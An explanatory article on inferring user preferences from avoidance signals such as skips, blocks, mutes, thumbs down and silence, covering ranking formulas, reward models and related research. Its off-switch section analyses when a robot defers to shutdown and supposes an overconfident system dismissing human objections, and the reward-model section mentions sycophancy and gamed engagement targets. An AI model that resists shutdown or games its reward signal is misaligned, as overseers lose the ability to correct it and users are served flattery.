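# Inferring preferences from avoidance signals such as blocks, mutes and skips

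## What avoidance signals are and how systems use them

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or songs each user sees, and in what order. They learn mostly from what users do, including when they skip, hide, mute or block something, or close the app. These acts of turning away are avoidance signals. Chat assistants receive them too, when a user gives an answer a thumbs down or abandons a conversation, and so do software agents, when someone rejects or undoes their work. To infer a preference from an avoidance signal, a system has to work out what the user wanted less of, which is rarely clear from the act alone.

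Suppose someone opens a video feed, skips a cooking video after two seconds, mutes a cousin who posts too often and blocks a stranger who sent insults. The feed should clearly stop showing posts from the cousin and the stranger. The skip is harder to interpret, because the person may dislike cooking or may already know the recipe. The stranger also posted about cycling, and it is unclear whether the block had anything to do with that. The feed's software needs a rule for each case, even if the rule is to change nothing.

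### Kinds of signal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places user behaviour on four spectrums. The first two are the user's state of mind, from impulsive to deliberative, and effort, from effortless to onerous. The third runs from inferred preferences, which a platform infers from behaviour (economists call these revealed preferences), to stated ones, which the user reports or sets. The fourth is clarity, or how confidently anyone can say what the signal measures. Settings and survey answers are at the clear end, while watch time, clicks, comments and even downvotes are at the ambiguous end. The taxonomy doesn't list skips among its examples, but a skip is a very short watch, so it belongs with the effortless, inferred and ambiguous signals.

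Platforms collect many vague signals, such as skips, and far fewer clear ones, such as deliberate complaints, largely because complaining takes more effort. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) used Spotify data from August 2018 to confirm an older finding that a quarter of all streamed songs are skipped within five seconds and only about half are heard to the end. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, most of which put the share of users who touch any ranking control, apart from following accounts, at a few percent.

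Engineers usually divide the signals, as *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) does, into explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike or a "not interested" click, and implicit negative feedback, such as a skip or a fast scroll past. Users don't always follow this division. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people, most of them users of the Chinese apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and found that some swipe past a video quickly on purpose to train the feed.

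The Georgetown spectrums leave out the target of the act. Li and colleagues supply it by recording the smallest thing each act applies to. Swiping past a post, marking it "not interested" and blocking a user all apply to a single object, while switching off personalisation or leaving the platform applies to the whole class of content. Treating a blocked user as one object hides a difference, though, because a block covers everything that person will ever post. With people separated from items, the signals fall into roughly this order:

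| Signal | Effort | Clarity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip or short watch | One swipe, or none | Low | One item |
| Thumbs down | One tap | Clear that something was wrong, unclear what | One item or answer |
| "Not interested", hide | A menu and a tap | Clear that the user wants less, unclear of what | One item, often standing for a type |
| Muted keyword | Typing in settings | High | A word, the nearest thing to a topic |
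| Mute, block | A menu and a tap or two | High about the person, low about the reason | One person |
| Report | Often a short form | High as a complaint, low as a sign of taste | One item or person |
| Leaving | Little to close the app, more to delete an account | Low | The whole service |

Few buttons let a user reject a topic directly, so when a feed drops a topic, its software has usually inferred the preference from the items or people the user has avoided.

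### Instruction and evidence

A block is both an instruction not to show the user a particular person again and evidence about the user's taste. A system can use that evidence to guess what else the user would rather not see, but the guess can be wrong, and the system can carry out the instruction completely without making it.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) sorts features into controls, where a user changes a setting, and feedback, where the system elicits a preference through something like a dislike button. However, the same button can serve both roles.

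The music service Pandora interprets a thumbs down narrowly. In the company forum thread *Two thumbs down algorithm*, a listener, 3C, asked about a belief that two thumbs down on one album would ban the artist from a station. A community manager replied that a thumbs down stops only that track, and only on that station, so the rest of the album keeps playing. Another listener complained that two thumbs down used to block the artist outright and called the change lousy. One thread cannot show what most listeners want, but it shows that a narrow interpretation can disappoint people too.

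Meta treats several of its buttons both as instructions about a particular post and as evidence about what else to show. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, "Hide" keeps a post from returning and also helps to limit similar content. The entry for muting mentions only the muted person's posts. In Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. Meta doesn't specify what counts as "similar", which is also the main question in interpreting the skipped cooking video.

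Reports need separate handling because a user who reports a post is alleging that it breaks the rules. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) points out that services usually offer one action for unwanted items and another for harmful ones. Platforms respond to reports differently. Instagram tries to show the reporter less content of the kind they reported, while Cunningham and colleagues note that a report need not affect the reporter's own ranking.

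*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a theory of how robots could learn from people, considers someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its movement or told it what to do. Choosing the off switch over these milder options gives the robot some evidence of what the person wants. How much a system can infer from that choice depends on what else the person could have done and how likely they were to do it.

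### From signal to feed

A large feed starts with far more posts than anyone will read and narrows them in stages. Meta says the Instagram feed gathers posts from the accounts a user follows, picks about 700 with a lightweight model, scores about 500 and sorts them by score. The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed, and the accompanying notes from May 2026 show where avoidance signals enter the process.

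Systems first use avoidance signals as filters. Before any scoring, X's software drops posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, along with posts that contain muted keywords. The filter treats the signal as an instruction, so these posts stay out however much interest the system predicts. Filtering has a drawback when it is based on dislike of a single item. *CoNRec* (2026), which builds a model of what users will reject, observes that current systems typically remove disliked items for good, so users never get to react to them again. The filter therefore can't register a change in someone's taste.

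The remaining posts go to a model that uses the user's recent history to predict how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on a given post. Eleven are actions such as liking, replying, sharing and lingering. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting. On X, blocking an author removes them from the user's feed, and the model also predicts how likely the user is to block authors they haven't encountered before.

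Meta's systems also predict less explicit kinds of avoidance. One Instagram model estimates how likely a user is to skip a post. Another, in Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, estimates the chance that a user will watch less than three seconds of a reel, Instagram's short video format. The inputs Meta lists show that such predictions reflect more than taste. For predicting whether a Facebook user will click the "X" that dismisses a post, Meta lists only counts of how many posts the user has viewed over recent days and weeks, which measure how much the user scrolls rather than what they like. For predicting a skip of the first post in the Instagram feed, the inputs include whether the user viewed the post. This exposure matters because passing over a post without seeing it reveals nothing about a user's preferences.

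Skips can also be part of a model's input. *Beyond Positive Signals* puts skips and likes together in the user's history, in time order, and marks which are negative, so that the model can use the skips when it predicts the next action.

The last step turns the predictions into one number, the ranking score. X gives the formula:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Cunningham and colleagues describe the typical core of a ranking algorithm as a weighted sum in which likes, reposts and shares have positive weights and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, though a full system often has hundreds of further terms.

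Suppose a like has a weight of 1 in the sum, a reply 5 and a block −50. A recipe with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A post mocking the user's home town has a 2% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a reply and a 0.3% chance of a block. It scores 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.27 and ranks above the recipe, although it is three times as likely to lead to a block.

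Rare actions such as blocks need a large weight to affect the score much, but that weight also magnifies small prediction errors. If the model overestimates the chance of a block by 0.2 percentage points, the recipe's score falls by 0.10, as much as its likes contributed.

### Reward models

User reactions affect a chat assistant mainly through training, since it has no list of posts to sort. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings often come from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict how good people will find a response. It can rate far more responses than people could read.

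The standard recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays it out, starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores imply a probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores counts, so a rejected answer is rated worse than the alternative but may still be good.

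Ordinary users seldom compare pairs of answers. They react to a single answer or, more often, do nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a response would receive a heart, labelling each response 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. They list a thumbs down, the end of a conversation and not returning the next day as other signals developers could use. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so nearly every 0 means that the user did not react. The lack of a reaction is weak evidence of dislike. In recommendation, according to *CoNRec*, a missing positive reaction usually means the user is neutral.

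Developers can give such predictions more or less influence over the assistant. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, reasoning that a thumbs down "usually means something went wrong". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes using predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs up only to help rank candidate answers, because they proved too easy to game as a direct training target. In both cases, a reaction has a wider effect than it would in a feed. Clicking "Show less" on Facebook changes that user's feed, whereas a thumbs down in a reward model's training data helps shape answers for everybody.

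### Two errors

The first error is to treat an act of dislike as a sign that the user wants more. For example, someone who writes an angry reply to a post about a miracle diet may find their feed full of diets the next day. The pipeline above makes this error easy. X's model has one prediction for replies, whatever their tone, and Meta counts commenting among the positive actions it uses to estimate how likely an Instagram user is to enjoy a post. Yet people also comment on things they dislike, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out, and some follow accounts they disapprove of to keep an eye on them.

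Posts written to provoke draw this kind of response. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of ragebait on Japanese X, tracked posts over time and found that ragebait gained reposts slightly faster than other posts. The gap was larger for replies and quotes, though counts alone cannot show how many of those replies were hostile. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had more direct evidence when he wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues).

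The second error is over-reading, which means concluding more from an act of avoidance than it supports. For example, a system might drop jazz from a listener's mixes because they skipped one jazz song on the way to work, though the skip may have had nothing to do with jazz. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models work out users' interests, lists fatigue and a poor fit with the moment among the reasons for a skip. It warns against classing someone as uninterested in cooking because they skipped several cooking videos, if they engage strongly with other food content. Listeners also often skip the end of a song, where there may be only silence or a long fade-out, and these skips carry almost no information about taste. A system can also over-read by turning one evening's irritation into a permanent filter.

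The first error is easier to notice than the second. The user sees the unwanted diet posts and can object to them. But once the system stops playing jazz, the listener may never get a chance to show that the guess was wrong. A designer who responds to the first error by penalizing content more heavily for every negative signal, including skips, will make the second error more often.

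## Theory: what follows from a skip, a block or no response

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a rule, now known as revealed preference, that someone who chooses x when y is also available prefers x to y. Under this rule, a viewer who picks one video from a screen of ten has turned down the other nine, and a recommender could count each as mildly disliked.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that people's choices don't always match their preferences, because people also act out of duty or commitment and may knowingly pick an option that leaves them worse off. For example, someone may sit through a cousin's dull holiday videos out of family loyalty, or block a singer whose songs they love in protest at the singer's politics.

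### Options the user never considered

Samuelson's rule also assumes that people consider everything on offer. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of a person who reads only the first page of search results. They pick the best result on that page, but the one they would have liked most may be on the second. Passing over an option therefore reveals a lower preference for it only if the person considered it.

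The same authors work out what an observer can still infer without knowing which options the person noticed. They make one assumption about attention, which is that removing an option the person had not noticed leaves the set of noticed options unchanged. If Γ(S) stands for the options that a person considers out of a set S, then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

The person then picks their favourite from Γ(S). Suppose a viewer picks video A from A, B and C, but picks C when B is missing. The viewer must have noticed B the first time, since removing an unnoticed video would have changed nothing. They still chose A, so they prefer A to B. An observer can't tell whether they prefer A to C, because they may have overlooked C the first time or A the second. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under the model, an observer can safely infer only the preferences revealed by such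 reversals and those that follow from them by transitivity.

In their supermarket example, a simpler rule gets a customer's preference backwards. A shop has two aisles, and the customer looks only in the first. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop always puts y in the first. The customer therefore never buys x while y is in stock, though she likes x better. An analyst who saw her buy y when x was available, and never the reverse, would conclude that she prefers y.

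Her choices during stock shortages correct the mistake. With all four products in stock, she finds y and z in the first aisle and buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she buys x. When z sells out too, t moves forward and she buys t. The first switch shows that she prefers z to y and the second that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y. In a feed, the ranking system determines which posts appear first, so its earlier predictions affect which posts users appear to reject.

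An observer using this method can infer nothing if a person's choices never reverse, because the person may have compared every option or looked only at the one they chose. The method is also hard to apply to feeds, which rarely show someone the same set of posts again with one missing. A platform can learn more by recording exposure, such as which posts appeared on the screen and for how long, though the user may not take in a post that appears.

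Inattention can reflect taste, as when someone stops looking at the sports section because it bores them. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that an analyst might want to count this as evidence of preference, but say the analyst would first need a more definite idea of how the person notices some options and misses others.

### How much a signal should change a belief

A listener who skips a song has usually heard some of it, so inattention is less of a problem. But people also skip songs they like. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers that follow are invented.

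Suppose a listener likes 60% of the songs a service plays, and skips 30% of the songs they like and 80% of those they dislike. Out of 100 songs, they dislike 40 and skip 32 of them. They like the other 60 and skip 18. Of the 50 skipped songs, 32 are ones they dislike, so

P(dislike | skip) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%

The skip raises the probability of dislike from 40% to 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that the listener likes the song. For a habitual skipper with the same tastes who skips 70% of the songs they like, a skip raises the probability of dislike only to 43%. Facebook had a similar problem with a small group of users who hid a very large number of posts.

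An explicit button works differently. Suppose the listener presses "not interested" on 2% of the songs they dislike and, mostly by accident, on 0.05% of those they like.

| Signal | Chance if disliked | Chance if liked | Probability of dislike afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip, ordinary listener | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Skip, habitual skipper | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| No skip, ordinary listener | 20% | 70% | 16% |
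| "Not interested" pressed | 2% | 0.05% | 96% |
| "Not interested" not pressed | 98% | 99.95% | About 40% |

The strength of a signal depends on the ratio between its chance of following a disliked song and its chance of following a liked one. A disliked song is 40 times as likely as a liked one to get a "not interested" press, but only 2.7 times as likely to be skipped by an ordinary listener and 1.1 times as likely to be skipped by a habitual skipper. However, people seldom press the button, and the absence of a press gives almost no information. When an ordinary listener lets a song play to the end, the probability of dislike falls from 40% to 16%.

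If the ordinary listener skips the same song again on another day, the probability of dislike rises to 83%, provided that the two skips are independent given the listener's opinion of the song. Often they are not. A listener who wants something to run to may skip the song both times for that reason, and the second skip then adds little evidence of dislike. A system that still treats the skips as independent will overestimate the probability of dislike.

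The same arithmetic shows that ignoring exposure overstates how strongly an unopened post suggests dislike. A feed user might dislike 40% of all posts and, among the posts they notice, open half of those they like and a tenth of those they dislike. If they notice every post, leaving one unopened raises the probability that they dislike it from 40% to 55%. If they notice only one post in five, the probability rises to just 42%.

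A system needs a separate calculation for each thing it might infer from a block. Take the stranger from the previous section, who sent insults and also posted about cycling. Suppose that a user who likes cycling would block the stranger 90% of the time, and a user who dislikes cycling 92% of the time. If the system started with a 40% probability that the user dislikes cycling, the block raises it to only about 40.5%, even though the block is very strong evidence that the user wants to be rid of the stranger.

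### Preference and the decision to respond

The listener example takes for granted how often the person skips songs they like and songs they dislike. A real system has to estimate such rates from logs, which record what people did and leave out what they thought. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple equation:

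Y = Y* × T

Here Y is the logged feedback, Y* is the user's true preference and T is the decision to respond, and each is either 1 or 0. If the feedback is copying a chatbot's answer, Y is 1 only when the user likes the answer (Y* = 1) and decides to respond (T = 1). The same equation fits complaints, with Y* as dislike and T as the willingness to complain.

The log records a 0 whether the user liked the answer but didn't act, disliked it but probably wouldn't have acted on a good one either, or disliked it but would have copied a good one.

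Averages over many users do not help. Suppose 8% of users copy a certain kind of answer. If preference and the decision to respond are independent for answers of this kind, the copying rate is the product of two probabilities, and many pairs give the same product:

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

In the first case, 80% of users like the answer, but only a tenth of those who like it copy it. In the second, 10% like it and most of them copy it. Both cases produce the same share of copies, so even an unlimited number of logs could not distinguish them. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the share of users who like the answer or how often those users copy it. Yet among the users who did nothing, 78% liked the answer in the first case and only 2% in the second.

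The probability of responding, or propensity, also varies with the kind of answer. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even if they enjoy it. A developer who treats every uncopied answer as a failure would train a model to rate conversational answers as bad.

Separating preference from propensity requires information from outside the log, or an assumption in place of it. The most direct source is a survey of randomly chosen users who would not otherwise have responded. If 80% of them like the answer and 8% of all users copy it, the propensity must be 10%. The survey will also have missing data if many people refuse to answer it.

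A platform could also vary the propensity to respond by experiment, for instance by showing a random half of users a prompt that makes them more likely to respond. If the prompt raises copying from 8% to 30% without changing what people think of the answer, then at least 30% of users like it, which rules out the explanation in which 10% do. The exact figure stays unknown unless nearly everyone who likes the answer responds when prompted.

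A service with both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can estimate the share of satisfied users if it makes a strong assumption about how likely each group is to respond. Suppose 8% of users give a thumbs up, 2% give a thumbs down and the rest do nothing. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, each user has a 10% chance of responding and 80% of users are satisfied. But if dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond, the same counts imply that 89% are satisfied, and the counts alone can't establish which assumption is right.

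Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate preference and another to estimate propensity. They prove that it recovers the right training objective on average if it correctly estimates how likely each user was to be in each situation. This condition is hard to meet because the two estimates are multiplied together, so swapping them would fit the logs equally well. Something other than the fit has to determine which one represents preference.

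### Missing not at random

Missing responses cause the most trouble when a person's decision to respond depends on the opinion the system is trying to learn. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

If a server fault deletes a random tenth of a music service's ratings, the rest still represent listeners' opinions. If older listeners rate fewer songs but the service knows everyone's age, it can correct for this by giving their ratings more weight. Neither ignoring the gaps nor weighting by age works when people avoid playing songs they expect to dislike, because the missing ratings would be lower on average than the recorded ones, even among listeners of the same age.

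In a hypothetical example, a listener would like 600 of the 1,000 songs in a catalogue and dislike the other 400. The listener chooses songs by artist and genre, and so plays 10% of the songs they would like and 1% of those they would dislike. The log then holds 60 liked songs and 4 disliked ones. A model trained on this log would estimate that the listener dislikes about 6% of the catalogue, when the true figure is 40%.

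If the service knew the two propensities, it could correct the log by weighting each song by one divided by its chance of being played. Each liked song in the log would count 10 times and each disliked one 100 times, which restores the original 600 and 400. But the log does not contain those propensities, and a small error in the 1% would change the result a lot. Asking listeners to rate songs picked at random avoids the problem, because their expectations no longer affect which songs get a rating.

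A permanent filter reduces a post's propensity, its probability of being shown, to zero. Weighting cannot correct for this because the log contains no responses to the filtered posts. The system would have to show the user a few of them again to test whether its inference was right.

### Fixing the meaning of one signal

A platform with many kinds of feedback can try to get round the identification problem by deciding in advance what one of them means. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this at Twitter, as X was then called. They represented whether a user values a notification as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user does and 0 if not. They then chose an anchor, a signal whose relation to V they were prepared to assume. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value:

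P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0

Once the anchor's meaning is fixed, we can work out what other behaviour means from how often it accompanies a press. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users press the button on 2% of the notifications they do not value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications that led them to reply, then they did not value a tenth of those notifications, since 0.2% is a tenth of 2%. A reply would therefore indicate value 90% of the time. If they press it on 0.6% of the notifications they click, a click would indicate value 70% of the time.

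The actual model allows for connections between behaviours, such as a user having to open a tweet before replying to it. It represents these connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. For every combination of behaviours, the method solves two equations to find how often the combination occurs with valued notifications and how often with unvalued ones.

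The solution depends on several assumptions about the anchor. The chance of a press must differ between valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else the user has done. A press must not affect the other behaviours in the model, which is plausible if pressing is the last thing a user does with a notification. A press must also be equally strong evidence about value whether or not the user opened the tweet first.

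Milli and colleagues also had to assume some numbers. They set the overall share of valued notifications at one half, and argue that this choice mainly affects the scale of the results. To estimate how people behave towards notifications they do and do not value, they compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They describe the method as a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks may get more clicks without providing more value.

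They fitted the model to three days of interactions with notifications by millions of users. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. The middle column comes from a version of the model without arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often".

| Behaviour | Without those arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 | 0 |
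| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marked as a favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The columns differ because users often click on a notification to see the tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. Clicking is therefore correlated with pressing the button, even though it is not itself a sign of dislike. In the invented example, suppose that users press the button on 4% of the notifications they click but do not value, twice the usual rate. If they press it on 1.2% of all the notifications they click, they do not value 30% of them. A model that ignores the correlation and assumes the usual 2% would estimate 60%.

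An even simpler model, which treated all behaviours as unrelated once value was known, gave impossible answers. It estimated the probability of value after someone turned notifications off at −99.74, which Milli and colleagues replaced with 0. A negative probability clearly shows that an assumption is wrong. Most numbers in the middle column are possible, however, and the researchers looked for the missing arrows only because those numbers were implausible.

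The full model can also capture combinations of actions that a weighted sum of separate actions would miss. A long session in the app raises the probability of value to 0.91 when it follows opening a notification from the home screen, but the probability is only 0.64 when the session follows a click inside the app, presumably because the person was already using Twitter and might have stayed anyway.

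The evidence that the model measures value is limited. Milli and colleagues checked whether its estimates fell in a sensible order, such as retweets above clicks. They added the arrows after an earlier version failed this check, which makes the final version's success weaker evidence, although they had also found in the data that people tend to click first. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers but did not report doing so. Their results also cover only notifications, which people may treat differently from posts in the main feed.

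If the designer misreads the anchor, every other estimate will be biased. A user who presses "See less often" could be judging the tweet or asking for fewer notifications. Suppose keen users enjoy the tweets but press the button because they receive too many notifications. The model would count tweets they enjoyed as worthless and would lower the value it assigns to whatever else these users tend to do. More data would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

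The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who sends a furious reply may never press "See less often", either because they are absorbed in the argument or because they want to see the answer. Few presses among replies then lead the model to treat the tweets as valued, so its estimate of 0.93 for replies does not show whether people value the tweets they argue with. Milli and colleagues reject favourites as an anchor for a similar reason, since people also favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They recommend studying why people use a button before relying on it.

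### Corrections and other choices

Each of these methods assumes something about what else the user could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* makes the assumption explicit by treating any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C. Each option c leads to some behaviour by the robot, written ψ(c), and the person's unknown preferences give that behaviour a value r. The chance that the person picks a particular option is then

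P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the same formula that reward models use for a choice between two answers.

Switching a robot off is the simplest case. The robot stays where it is if the person presses the switch and carries on with its plan if they do nothing. Pressing the switch is evidence that staying put is better than carrying on. If stopping is worth two points more to the person and β is 1, they press the switch 88% of the time. If β is 0.1, they press it 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so the robot should infer very little from a press.

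A correction usually carries more information than a simple rejection. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a table edge, they choose that push over the others they could have given, so the robot can infer which direction they wanted as well as that something was wrong. A recommender gets a similar advantage when a user can select "fewer videos about diets" instead of only being able to close the app.

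The formula also changes how to interpret a thumbs down. Experiments have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* therefore treats a punishment as a sign that the robot did worse than expected, not necessarily that it did badly. By the same reasoning, a user who has come to expect excellent answers from a chat assistant could give a merely good one a thumbs down.

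People can reveal what they avoid without doing anything directed at the machine. If a robot can reach its destination by a paved path or across a carpet, and it finds the carpet spotless, it can infer that people have been walking round the carpet. The inference fails if nobody has been in the room since the carpet was laid, which is another case of the exposure problem.

The main weakness of the approach is that it relies on a guess about which options the user had, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about their preferences. For example, a viewer may skip a video they find offensive. A system designed on the assumption that the viewer could have pressed "not interested" may interpret the skip as mild dislike. But many apps place that button inside a menu, and a viewer who has never found it didn't have that option.

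### The off switch

A system that can infer preferences from a shutdown also has a reason to allow one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human but which is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can at once take an action whose value to the human is U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

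Suppose the robot believes there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value and always decides correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

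The result holds only if the human's choice carries information about U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would generally do better to decide for itself. Human error also makes the choice less informative. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action would turn out well or badly. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once if e is below about 46%.

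A more confident robot tolerates much less error. If it believes there is a 95% chance that the action is good, waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time. The paper uses a different model of error, in which people seldom make mistakes when the stakes are high, but reaches the same general conclusion. A robot completely certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs.

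This is sometimes the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a large red off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident system to dismiss a sensible objection as a mistake. At the other extreme, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is of little use.

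People might also try to mislead a system that learns from their objections. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's decision as a message to the robot and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. The paper assumes that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. A commercial feed has other objectives, such as revenue, so the finding doesn't directly apply to it.

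### Silence

Doing nothing can also be a choice, and its meaning depends on the person's habits. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore mistakes, so an unrewarded dog can conclude that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, not being scolded means the dog did well.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this idea into a model. A trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider correct and μ₋ after one they consider wrong, and misjudges the action with probability ε. The chances of silence are then

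P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly gives rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If an action initially had a 50% chance of being correct, silence lowers that chance to 14%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two values of μ reversed, silence raises it to 86%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence doesn't change the chance that the action was correct.

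Loftin and colleagues studied how people give feedback in practice by asking volunteers to train a cartoon dog on a screen. Rats ran in from twelve points around the edge, one every two seconds, and the dog had to learn to run towards them. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classed each session by whether the volunteer responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions, and whether they responded to more than half of its wrong ones.

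| Trainer's habit | Meaning of silence | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | Disapproval | 125 |
| Rewards and punishes | Little or nothing | 93 |
| Mostly punishes | Approval | 6 |
| Rarely responds | Unclear | 3 |

So silence was a form of disapproval in a little over half of the 227 sessions. The proportion depended heavily on who took part. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, and in the first study, participants with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used both rewards and punishments in 151 of 178 sessions with the same cartoon dog.

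The researchers then tested whether a program could infer each trainer's habit. The program first learns the right action in some situations from explicit rewards and punishments. It can then check whether silence tends to follow right or wrong actions in those situations, and use the answer to interpret silence elsewhere. In the second volunteer study, this program learned the whole task correctly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. The difference was statistically significant, though only 26 people completed training.

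A harder task on a grid used simulated trainers. When the trainer mostly gave rewards, the program that inferred the trainer's feedback habits needed an average of 69 steps to identify the right behaviour, compared with 153 for one that ignored silence. A program that took silence as approval failed to learn the task in most runs with this trainer. With a trainer who mostly punished, treating silence as disapproval failed in the same way. Ignoring silence therefore slows learning but is fairly safe, while misinterpreting it can prevent learning altogether.

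Habits can also change as the learner improves. In the first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions kept to one habit throughout, and the most common change was from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing. One volunteer described overlooking mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them later, once it should have known better, so silence after a mistake meant something different at the end of that session than at the start.

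The program succeeded under conditions that are rare for a feed or a chat assistant. The volunteers knew they were teaching and watched every action, and each situation had one right response that came up repeatedly. They also gave enough explicit feedback for the program to learn what their silence meant. In the data on hearts that Han and colleagues used at Meta, users reacted to about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a system has very little from which to learn any one person's habits.

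## User studies: what people mean when they avoid something

The models in the previous section require assumptions about what people saw and thought. Researchers can check some of those assumptions by tracking people's eye movements, interviewing them or running experiments.

### Search results that people pass over

A searcher who clicks the third result on a page may have rejected the first two or never looked at them. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) investigated this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* with 34 undergraduates at Cornell University, who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. An eye tracker recorded where they looked and produced usable data for 29 of them.

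The students mostly read from the top down. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second result 83% of the time and the first 74%. They looked at the result just below a click only about half the time. A searcher is therefore more likely to have considered and turned down an unclicked result above a click than one below it.

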